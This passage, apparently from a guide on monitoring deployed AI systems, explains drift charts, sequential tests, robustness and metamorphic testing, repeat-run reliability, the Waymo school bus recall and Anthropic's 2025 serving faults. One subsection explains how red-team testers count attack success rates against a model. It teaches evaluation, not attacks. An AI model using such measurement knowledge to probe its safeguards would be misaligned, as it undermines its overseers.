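Testing each week separately also wastes information, because four slightly bad weeks in a row are suspicious even if none is alarming alone. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up these small shortfalls. Factories have long used control charts like this one to separate ordinary variation from changes with a specific cause, and *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends them for hospital AI.

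Write *x* for this week's error rate, *μ₀* for the usual rate and *k* for an allowance that absorbs ordinary variation. The chart updates a running sum *S*:

S = max(0, previous S + x − μ₀ − k)

It raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives the common settings as half a standard deviation (σ) for *k* and 4σ for *h*.

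The pharmacy marks 200 answers a week, and normally 16% are wrong. The standard deviation of the weekly rate is 2.6 points, so *k* is 1.3 and *h* is 10.4.

| Week | Error rate | Error rate − 16 − 1.3 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | −2.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 18.0% | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 14.5% | −2.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 20.0% | +2.7 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 19.5% | +2.2 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 18.5% | +1.2 | 6.1 |
| 7 | 21.0% | +3.7 | 9.8 |
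| 8 | 19.0% | +1.7 | 11.5 (alarm) |

No single week here would have failed an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, which requires an error rate of at least 21.1%.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay in detecting a real decline. The next table shows approximate averages for a lasting rise of one standard deviation in the weekly rate, assuming that weekly rates follow a normal distribution and counting only alarms for a decline in quality.

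| Rule | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Any week more than 1.96σ too high | 9 months | 6 weeks |
| Any week more than 3σ too high | 14 years | 44 weeks |
| CUSUM, h = 3σ | 2.3 years | 6 weeks |
| CUSUM, h = 4σ | 6.5 years | 8 weeks |
| CUSUM, h = 5σ | 18 years | 10 weeks |

Each σ added to the CUSUM threshold delays detection by about two weeks and nearly triples the time between false alarms. This is worthwhile unless two extra weeks of errors would be very harmful. CUSUM has less of an advantage for large, sudden failures, because a single week of data is enough to detect them.

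Results on real data are mixed. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) reports few false alarms and short delays with CUSUM. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness monitoring for clinical risk models, added artificial drift to 48 runs and tried thresholds of 4σ, 6σ and 8σ. Each threshold missed the drift in at least one run. The average delay also makes strict thresholds look better than they are, because it leaves out runs with no alarm. *KAISEN* therefore recommends no default threshold. A team should first decide how many false alarms it can tolerate, then find the matching threshold on its own data from a stable period, and repeat this when its population changes.

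A change in the patient population can also set off a chart's alarm. For example, a hospital that opens a geriatric ward might mistake the effect of older patients for a decline in the model unless its chart adjusts for age. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* used a version of CUSUM that adjusts for age and sex to track how often chest X-ray models reported a finding, but it did not track how often they were right.

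### A test that allows constant checking

CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur on average. Podkopaev and Ramdas offer a stronger guarantee, a limit on the chance of ever raising one, however often the team looks. They call a model's expected error its risk. For the pharmacy, the risk is the share of wrong answers, and the test works as follows:

1. Choose a tolerance, the rise in risk that the team is willing to accept, here 5 points.
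2. Estimate the original risk from labelled cases and add a margin for sampling error. If 16% of 1,000 answers were wrong and the margin is 2.5 points, the upper bound is 18.5%.
3. After each newly labelled case, compute a lower bound on the current risk.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance, here 23.5%.

The lower bound has to come from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds, one for each look at the data, that have a high probability of all being correct. An ordinary confidence interval has a high probability of being correct only at a single look chosen in advance.

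A betting game shows how this is possible. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that more than 23.5% of the assistant's answers are wrong. Each wrong answer increases the gambler's money by 27.5%, and each right answer reduces it by 8.5%. If the true error rate is 23.5% or less, the money doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the game runs. If 30% of answers are wrong, the money roughly triples with every 100 answers and passes $20 after about 280, in the pharmacy's second week. The lower bound exceeds 23.5% once bets like this one have reached $20 against that rate and every lower one. Nobody knows the best bet size beforehand, so in practice the methods learn it from earlier cases and usually take somewhat longer.

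*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea within a single task. Its test checks an agent after every step and stops runs that seem likely to fail.

If each of the two bounds has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove this without assuming anything about the kind of drift. Their result requires true labels, though these may arrive late, and an error measure with a fixed maximum.

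The guarantee also means that the alarm can miss a real decline. A true error rate of 22% is 6 points above the original and so exceeds the tolerance, but it will rarely trigger the alarm at 23.5%, no matter how many new answers the pharmacy marks. Only a larger original sample would bring the alarm line closer to 21%.

A more serious weakness is that, when risk drifts, the test tracks the average since monitoring began. Suppose the assistant works normally for a year, during which the pharmacy marks 10,400 answers, and its error rate then jumps to 30%. The average would not reach 23.5% until the pharmacy had marked another 12,000 answers, 60 weeks later. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. This gives up the lifetime guarantee. If the pharmacy starts a test each week, each with at most a 1% chance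 of ever raising a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 weeks.

### Monitoring with few labels or none

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapted the test for models whose outcomes come too late in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They train a second model to estimate how wrong the main model is likely to be on each input. The estimates can be crude, as long as they tend to be higher for cases with larger errors. They use older labelled data to pick a cut-off above which most cases actually have large errors, then track the share of cases above it after deployment.

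On four datasets with artificial shifts, this method detected 83% of the shifts that the same test flagged when given the true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version, which puts the estimated errors straight into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained each model on 2014 census data from one US state and tested it on data from other states and years. Their method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, with about 2% of its alarms false, while the simpler version detected 1%.

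The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the share of cases that are above the cut-off but actually fine doesn't rise after launch. The researchers found only small violations in their experiments, but a team without labels can't check for them. Like other monitors without labels, the method also misses concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

A few true labels remove the need for that assumption. Zhang and colleagues keep the sequential test but estimate the current risk with prediction-powered inference, which uses those labels to correct a grader's marks. In their experiments, the monitor received one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones at each step.

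| Experiment | Risk passes the limit | Alarm, labels only | Alarm, labels and grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, increasing noise | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
| Language model, harder questions | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

A monitor with no labels failed to raise an alarm during the image experiment. Adding the grader to the labels shortened the delay modestly, by 40 steps out of 200 in one case and 30 out of 250 in the other. The gain also depends on the grader. With the weight on the grader fixed at 1, the weakest of five graders led to an alarm at step 528, hardly earlier than with labels alone, and the strongest led to one at step 461. Adjusting the weight from past data brought the alarms forward to steps 509 and 450. A poor grader can even delay the alarm, because the corrected estimate can take a wider range of values and so needs a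 larger safety margin.

Zhang and colleagues found these delays with a lenient setting that allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A team that allows only a 5% chance would wait longer with either method. If labels take 30 days to arrive, as they do for surgical complications, those 30 days add to the delay.

### A detectable change and a harmful one

With enough data, a test can detect changes too small to matter, and some large changes do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained an image model on clean handwritten digits, gave it distorted ones, and set the test to raise an alarm if errors rose by 10 points. Blurred digits and digits with a zigzag drawn across them looked obviously different but did not consistently trigger the alarm. Digits shifted within the frame triggered it consistently, although a person would hardly notice the change. In a similar experiment with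 photographs, only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

A monitor that tracks only a model's inputs can't distinguish a real decline in performance from chance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulated a clinic in which the share of unsuitable images rose from at most 1% a day to between 3% and 5%. CUSUM flagged the change after two days, which is useful for detecting that the wrong scans are being sent.

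Even a change in outcomes may have nothing to do with quality. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* applied the chart to births and found 27 babies with low scores on the Apgar test, a quick rating of a newborn's condition, when the usual rate predicted about 17. It warns that a signal shows only that the rate has changed, and that any investigation should begin by checking the data. A real decline can also be acceptable. Kübler and colleagues note that a compressed model may be worth using despite a small loss of accuracy if it is much faster or cheaper. The tolerance in the sequential test expresses that judgement as a number, which the team has to choose on non-statistical grounds.

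The opposite case, a serious decline that barely changes the overall error rate, is more dangerous. Suppose the share of answers that recommend a dangerous dose rises from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The overall error rate would rise by 0.02 percentage points, far too little for any of these tests to detect. A pharmacist who checks 200 answers a week would find one about every four months instead of once a year.

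## Does the system still work when inputs are unusual or hostile?

A random sample of 200 answers will seldom include one to a customer who misspelled a rare drug's name, and may never include one to a customer trying to find out a lethal dose. Robustness tests include such inputs on purpose. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) groups novel, corrupted, drifted and malicious inputs together as out-of-distribution data, or inputs unlike those the model learned from. That group is too broad for testing because what counts as success differs between these types of input.

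Natural variation comes from new places, devices and people, such as a second hospital, another brand of thermometer or customers who write in dialect. The right answers may differ there, so the team needs labelled cases from the new setting. Small changes such as a typo, a rewording or a different order of options shouldn't affect the right answer, so the team can compare the outputs with each other. Someone trying to make the system fail chooses each input after seeing the last output, so average performance with ordinary customers is a poor guide to that person's chance of succeeding.

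### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test states how the output should respond to a change in the input, then checks whether it does. Software testers have used the method since the late 1990s when nobody knows a program's right output in advance. In the simplest kind, the output should stay the same. If the hospital sends one patient's creatinine through the old laboratory feed and the new one, both records should get the same risk estimate. A difference reveals the fault before anyone knows whether the patient has sepsis. Other tests specify which way the output may change. If a customer removes a medicine from their list, the assistant should not report a new interaction.

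Suppose the pharmacy draws 200 questions from last week's traffic and rewords each in four ways: formally, with a misspelled drug name, in keywords only, and with an irrelevant story at the start. The assistant answers all 1,000 versions. A pharmacist writes one correct answer per question, which applies to all five versions.

| Versions answered correctly | Questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
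| All 5 | 146 | 730 |
| 4 | 17 | 68 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| None | 17 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 840 |

Average accuracy is 840 out of 1,000, or 84%. Worst accuracy counts a question as correct only if the assistant gets every version right, which gives 146 out of 200, or 73%. Separate scores for each wording could hide this gap, because different questions fail under different wordings. Those scores might range from 80% for keywords to 87% for the customers' own words.

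Without the pharmacist's answers, the test would still flag the 37 questions with a mix of right and wrong answers. It could miss the 17 that the assistant always got wrong, for instance by copying the same outdated leaflet each time.

Adding rewordings can lower worst accuracy but can't raise it, so two results are comparable only if they use the same number and kind of rewordings. Some answers would also change even if the wording stayed the same. The team can ask each original question five times to measure how much of the gap this explains.

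Rewording a question can change its meaning. If a language model writes four rewordings of each question and changes the meaning in 5% of them, the share of questions with at least one bad rewording is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. That is as large as the share of questions with mixed results in the table, so a person should at least check the rewording behind each failure.

Published benchmark scores are also sensitive to wording. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, reworded the questions in six common benchmarks and tested 34 language models on them. Scores fell significantly, but the models' ranking stayed fairly stable. A pharmacy could therefore use such a benchmark to choose between two models, but should not expect the published accuracy on its own customers' questions.

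### Familiar and shifted data

A similar pattern holds for natural variation. In *Accuracy on the Line*, John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues (2021) tested many image models on familiar data and on shifted data, such as wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. Most models scored lower on the shifted data, but those that did better on familiar data usually did better on shifted data too. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models lay close to a line.

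The pattern was weaker for some artificial distortions and for tissue slides from a different hospital. One likely reason is that a model can depend on a clue that works only in its original setting. Suppose two sepsis scores are equally accurate at one hospital, but only one relies heavily on whether a doctor has ordered a lactate test. At a hospital that orders the test for everyone, that score would lose its best clue, a problem you couldn't predict from the two scores' equal accuracy at the first hospital.

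The line also doesn't show how accurate one model will be at one site. Wong and colleagues found that the AUC of the second Epic sepsis model differed between health systems even after local tuning, so another hospital would still need its own labels.

### Counting hostile attempts

For hostile inputs, the usual measure is the attack success rate. Testers write a list of things the system must not do, make up to *k* attempts at each, and report the share for which at least one attempt succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and attempts are independent, that share is:

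1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten and about 63% for a hundred. An attack success rate is therefore almost meaningless without the number of attempts.

Real targets differ in difficulty. If attacks never succeed on half of them and succeed 2% of the time on the other half, the average success rate per attempt is 1%. After a hundred attempts on each target, at least one attack will have succeeded on 43% of them, and that share can never exceed 50%. Testers have to measure the success rate over many attempts because they can't calculate it from the average for one. A person who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts.

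Grader errors add up in the same way. If the grader wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless outputs as successes, then after a hundred attempts on each target, 39% of the targets will show at least one success even if the system never failed. A person should read each claimed success before anyone changes the system, particularly since making a model more robust can reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

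### Waymo and stopped school buses

Stopped school buses are a small but ordinary part of city driving. Every US state requires drivers in both directions to stop for one on a two-lane road without a median. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had plenty of general driving experience. By July 2025 its driving system had covered 100 million miles, and its cars were adding about two million a week, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

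Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most cars in mid-September. The software already had features to keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and these had not caused the fault before. The release changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. After that, it could wrongly classify a car waiting at a school bus as being in the way, and the car would drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

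Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a school bus. A media report showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus in Atlanta on the same date, near students who were getting off, and this prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. The recall report says that engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem* (early 2026), Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, argues that Waymo reacted only under public pressure. The recall report gives no exact date for the engineers' analysis, so it is unclear whether the analysis came before NHTSA's investigation.

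In Austin, Texas, no bus driver had reported a problem. The school district reviewed its bus camera video only after the Atlanta case, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. It found 19 violations involving Waymo vehicles between 19 August and 14 November, FOX 7 Austin reported in *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

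Waymo sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November, ahead of its normal release schedule. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which put the fault and the fix on the official record but required no further repair. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

### Did the fix work?

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's lawyers complained on 20 November that five violations happened after Waymo's 5 November letter about the update. Those five are weak evidence that the update failed, because all 19 videos date from 14 November or earlier, when some cars may still have had the old software.

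The later cases are more troubling. Austin's total reached 24 violations by mid-January, after five more in about five and a half school weeks. At the autumn rate of about 1.5 a week, the expected number would be about eight, and chance alone would produce five or fewer about 19% of the time. The new violations show that the fix was incomplete, but their number is consistent with both the "material improvement" that Waymo claimed and no improvement.

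One of the January cases had a different cause. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was loading students and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Koopman also points out that in many of the videos the car never visibly stopped or slowed, which the recall report's explanation doesn't cover. There was probably more than one fault, so fixing the first would have left the others in place.

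Violations continued into the spring. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports one on 25 March 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet concluded that the fix failed, and it treats the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

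"Most" is hard to interpret without a rate of incidents per encounter. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. More incidents could fall in the longer period even if each encounter had become safer. In December 2025, NHTSA had requested the missing figures: the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and the software version in each incident (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

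The comparison with human drivers has the same gap. Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and do so better than people (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Koopman replies that 24 violations among roughly 200 Waymo cars in Austin amount to 12%, against about 1% of human drivers. But a robotaxi probably passes many more buses in a day than a private car does, so counting violations per car makes Waymo look worse than counting them per encounter would. Data on violations per encounter for both groups would be needed to settle the matter.

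### Testing for rare conditions

In early December, Waymo tested two cars with seven school buses in a district parking lot for four hours. A district official said that two or three more violations followed. The test was too small to rule them out. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. Even if the cars had made 200 perfect stops, the rate could still be 1.5%, which would mean 30 violations a week in 2,000 encounters. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure, and those encounters have to resemble the ones on the road.

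Collecting all of those in live traffic would put children at risk, so most must come from simulations, recordings and staged encounters. Metamorphic tests are useful here because the rule is simple. A car facing an extended stop arm should stay where it is, regardless of the make of the bus, the lighting, the angle of approach or what other drivers do. On 12 January, the Waymo car set off after four other vehicles had passed the bus.

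Each test has to run until the school bus retracts its stop arm. If the test ended when the car stopped, the car in the January case would have passed, and so would many cars with the original fault. The test must also include the remote workers, with the same prompts and time pressure they have in service, because in January the software stopped the car correctly but a remote worker gave the wrong answer.

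Rare conditions need their own scores too. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's safety chief cites 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. That could be true of a car that often fails at school buses, since they make up so little of its driving. Past mileage is also weak evidence, because Koopman observes that most of the 100 million miles were driven on other versions of the software, and the August release made the cars mishandle school buses by changing a general prediction method. A team therefore has to repeat its rare-condition tests even for releases that seem unrelated to them.

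Until a system passes testing under a given condition, the safest option is to keep it out of that condition. Koopman recommends treating stopped school buses as outside the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which its developer intends it to work. Austin similarly asked Waymo to halt operations during the hours when school buses carry students, but Waymo declined.

Knowing which rare conditions to test is harder. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 because they might drive into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes and others had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The hand-signal failures may have had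 a different cause from the failure at school buses, but in both cases a car drove on when it should have kept waiting. After the first such failure, a test suite should cover every signal that tells a driver to stay stopped, including those from crossing guards, railway barriers and police officers.

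## Does the system give the same quality every time?

Reliability has two parts that need different tests. Availability is the share of requests that get a response in time. A service with 99.9% availability is down for about 43 minutes a month, and ordinary monitoring software can measure this because a missing response is obvious. Consistency is how often the system succeeds when it gets the same task again, so measuring it requires repeating tasks and judging every answer.

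The hospital's risk score gives the same estimate for the same readings, so its reliability depends mostly on whether the laboratory results arrive and the server produces a score every hour. The pharmacy's assistant can answer every message within seconds but still tell one customer that two medicines are safe together and the next not to combine them.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and when the temperature setting is zero, the software picks the most probable one.

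Answers can still vary, partly because computers round numbers, which makes the order of addition matter. For example, (10²⁰ + 0.1) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1 gives 0.1. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that 16-bit number formats round more coarsely than 32-bit ones.

Adding the same numbers in the same order always gives the same result, so rounding alone doesn't make answers unpredictable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation to batching. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of this batch affects the order it adds numbers in. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a given batch can be made to produce the same result every time, but a customer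 can't control which batch a request lands in. That depends on how busy the server is.

At temperature zero, a rounding difference changes the answer only if it changes which token is most probable, so the top tokens must be nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation was negligible for token probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. If the pharmacy's assistant gives one dose a probability close to 1, server load is unlikely to change the answer. If two leaflets disagree and the assistant gives 10 mg and 20 mg nearly equal probability, server load can decide which dose the customer sees. One changed token affects every later token, so two answers can soon have little in common. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions.

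Engineers can prevent this by making the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 completions were identical, but generation was slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, adopted the method. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that the number and type of graphics chips also change outputs and accuracy.

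Identical answers make faults easier to reproduce, but they aren't necessarily better. If the wrong option narrowly wins the near tie, every customer who sends that exact question gets the wrong dose, even though adding a comma may produce the right one.

### At least once or every time

Two measures describe repeated tries. Write *p* for the chance of success on a task in one try, and suppose the system makes *k* independent tries at each task:

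pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = average over tasks of pᵏ

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k tries, and pass^k is the chance that all k tries succeed. With one try, both equal the ordinary success rate. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) traces pass@k to a 2021 paper on writing code and pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 customer-service benchmark.

The following three systems all succeed on 90% of single tries.

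| System | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% success on every task | Almost 100% | 43% |
| 100% on half of the tasks, 80% on the rest | Almost 100% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

Pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct, is useful to a programmer who can run automatic checks on the attempts and keep one that works. Customers asking a pharmacy's AI system a question can't do that, because they don't know which answer is right. Pass^8 is the better measure for them, since it gives the chance that eight customers asking the same question all get a correct answer. It is also better for an agent that issues refunds, because a mistaken refund is hard to reverse.

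The last system in the table is the easiest to make safe. It always fails on the same tasks, so staff can find those tasks and send them to a pharmacist. Retrying them won't help. But pass^8 doesn't measure the chance that a customer who asks eight different questions gets eight correct answers. If the questions are chosen at random, that chance is 43% for all three systems.

Testers have to estimate these measures from a limited number of runs. *WRIT* (2026) estimates pass^k for a task as the share of all possible sets of *k* completed runs that contain no failure. If nine of ten runs succeed, there are 45 ways to choose eight runs, and nine of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 20%. Raising the observed 90% to the eighth power gives 43%, but this shortcut overstates pass^k on average. Ten runs of one task provide little evidence with either method, and the estimate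 becomes useful only when averaged over many tasks.

### Have agents become more reliable?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. This definition is broader than NIST's because it includes robustness and safety. The paper splits reliability into twelve measures under four headings.

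| Dimension | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar steps and similar costs |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds when tools fail, data formats change or users reword a request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates right answers from wrong ones |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

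Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, running each task five times. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files. In τ-bench, agents change bookings and issue refunds for simulated customers. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

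Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcomes remained inconsistent, even for the newest models. The newer models' confidence matched their average success rate more closely, and they broke fewer rules, but on GAIA they became no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. Most agents coped well with simulated tool failures, but rewording a request still lowered some agents' accuracy.

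It's less clear that reliability has fallen behind accuracy, because the two scales aren't comparable. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's scores, defines outcome consistency for a task as (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails therefore scores a perfect 1, and one whose success rate rises from 0% to 50% drops from 1 to 0. The tracker's least accurate agent, at 17%, has a higher outcome consistency than ten of the other 14. The overall reliability score leaves out safety, which the researchers report separately so that good averages don't hide rare disasters.

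More recent tests use more runs and newer models. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. A run passed only if the agent left the records in the right state.

| Model | Average success | Success in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
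| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt at more than twice as many tasks. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once, so a demonstration of only its best attempts would be very misleading. A language model played the customers, which may account for some of the variation. Many of the failed runs ended normally after valid changes to the records, so a monitor that checked only for error messages would miss them.

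Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, found a much smaller gap among the best models. They ran 19 models five times on 467 tasks that involve requests to other software. For the leading models, the rate of success in all five runs was 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below the average success rate, compared with 26 points for the weakest. Five runs are a milder test than 20, and most models passed about nine in ten of the single-step tasks. Even so, the models differed far more in how consistently they succeeded than in whether they could succeed at least once. The share of tasks completed at least once in five runs ranged from 85% to 92% across models, while the share completed in all five ranged from 42% to 86%.

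Wan and colleagues also tested the common argument that small error rates compound over long tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single steps, which would give a 35% success rate on 20-step chains if errors were independent. Its actual success rate was 73%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which didn't check every intermediate step. The rest is probably because an agent that handles the early steps of a task tends to handle the later ones too. Multiplying single-step success rates can therefore underestimate how reliable an agent is on long tasks.

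The better model may depend on how a team uses it. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test on difficult programming tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. A team that can check several attempts would prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while one that needs the first attempt to be right might prefer GPT-6 Astra.

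### Three faults in Claude in 2025

Benchmarks of this kind usually test a working installation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in the software and servers that ran its Claude models, which made the models perform worse for some users in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 5 August | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 4 to 16 September |
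| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | The software sometimes discarded the most probable token | 4 to 12 September |

The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers sent many more to the wrong ones, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. Some people therefore had much worse service than average, while others noticed nothing.

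A misconfiguration of servers with Google's TPU chips caused the corrupted output. It gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context.

The compiler fault had a longer history. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a chip. In December 2024, engineers noticed that Claude's software on TPUs occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones, so they could produce different results for which token was the most probable, and the engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper fault. To save time, the software used an approximate search for the most probable tokens, and with some combinations of batch size and model setup this search could pick entirely the wrong ones. The error also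 appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were running.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't start investigating until late in the month. Its usual release checks were benchmarks, spot checks by engineers, and canary releases (which go to a small group first), and none of them exposed the problem.

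Anthropic says its benchmarks were too noisy and didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Detection would have been hard anyway because only a small share of requests was affected. Even if every misrouted request had failed, the overall success rate would have dropped by less than 1 percentage point in early August, and detecting a 1-point drop with fresh questions takes about 20,000 answers per run. Spot checks were unlikely to catch a compiler fault that could affect one request but not the next identical one. Anthropic doesn't explain in detail why the canary releases didn't catch the problems, but a small group of users would have produced few bad answers. The change of 29 August also did damage only because the routing fault was already there.

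Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce. The reports they had were contradictory, because each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

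Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the faulty releases, and replaced the approximate search with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It also added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better separate working installations from broken ones. It promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use and to develop tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy. These are sensible remedies for the faults it found, but Anthropic published no figures on how much worse the affected answers were or how small a decline the new tests can detect.

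### Checking a model from outside

The pharmacy rents its language model, so it sees only the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists what a provider might serve under the same name, deliberately or by mistake: a smaller model, a further-trained version, or a different company's model. Ordinary differences in software can also affect quality. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that identical open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have performed differently at different providers.

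A customer can send the same probe prompts at regular intervals and compare the answers. Because answers vary anyway, one changed answer proves nothing, and the comparison has to be statistical. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a very cheap version:

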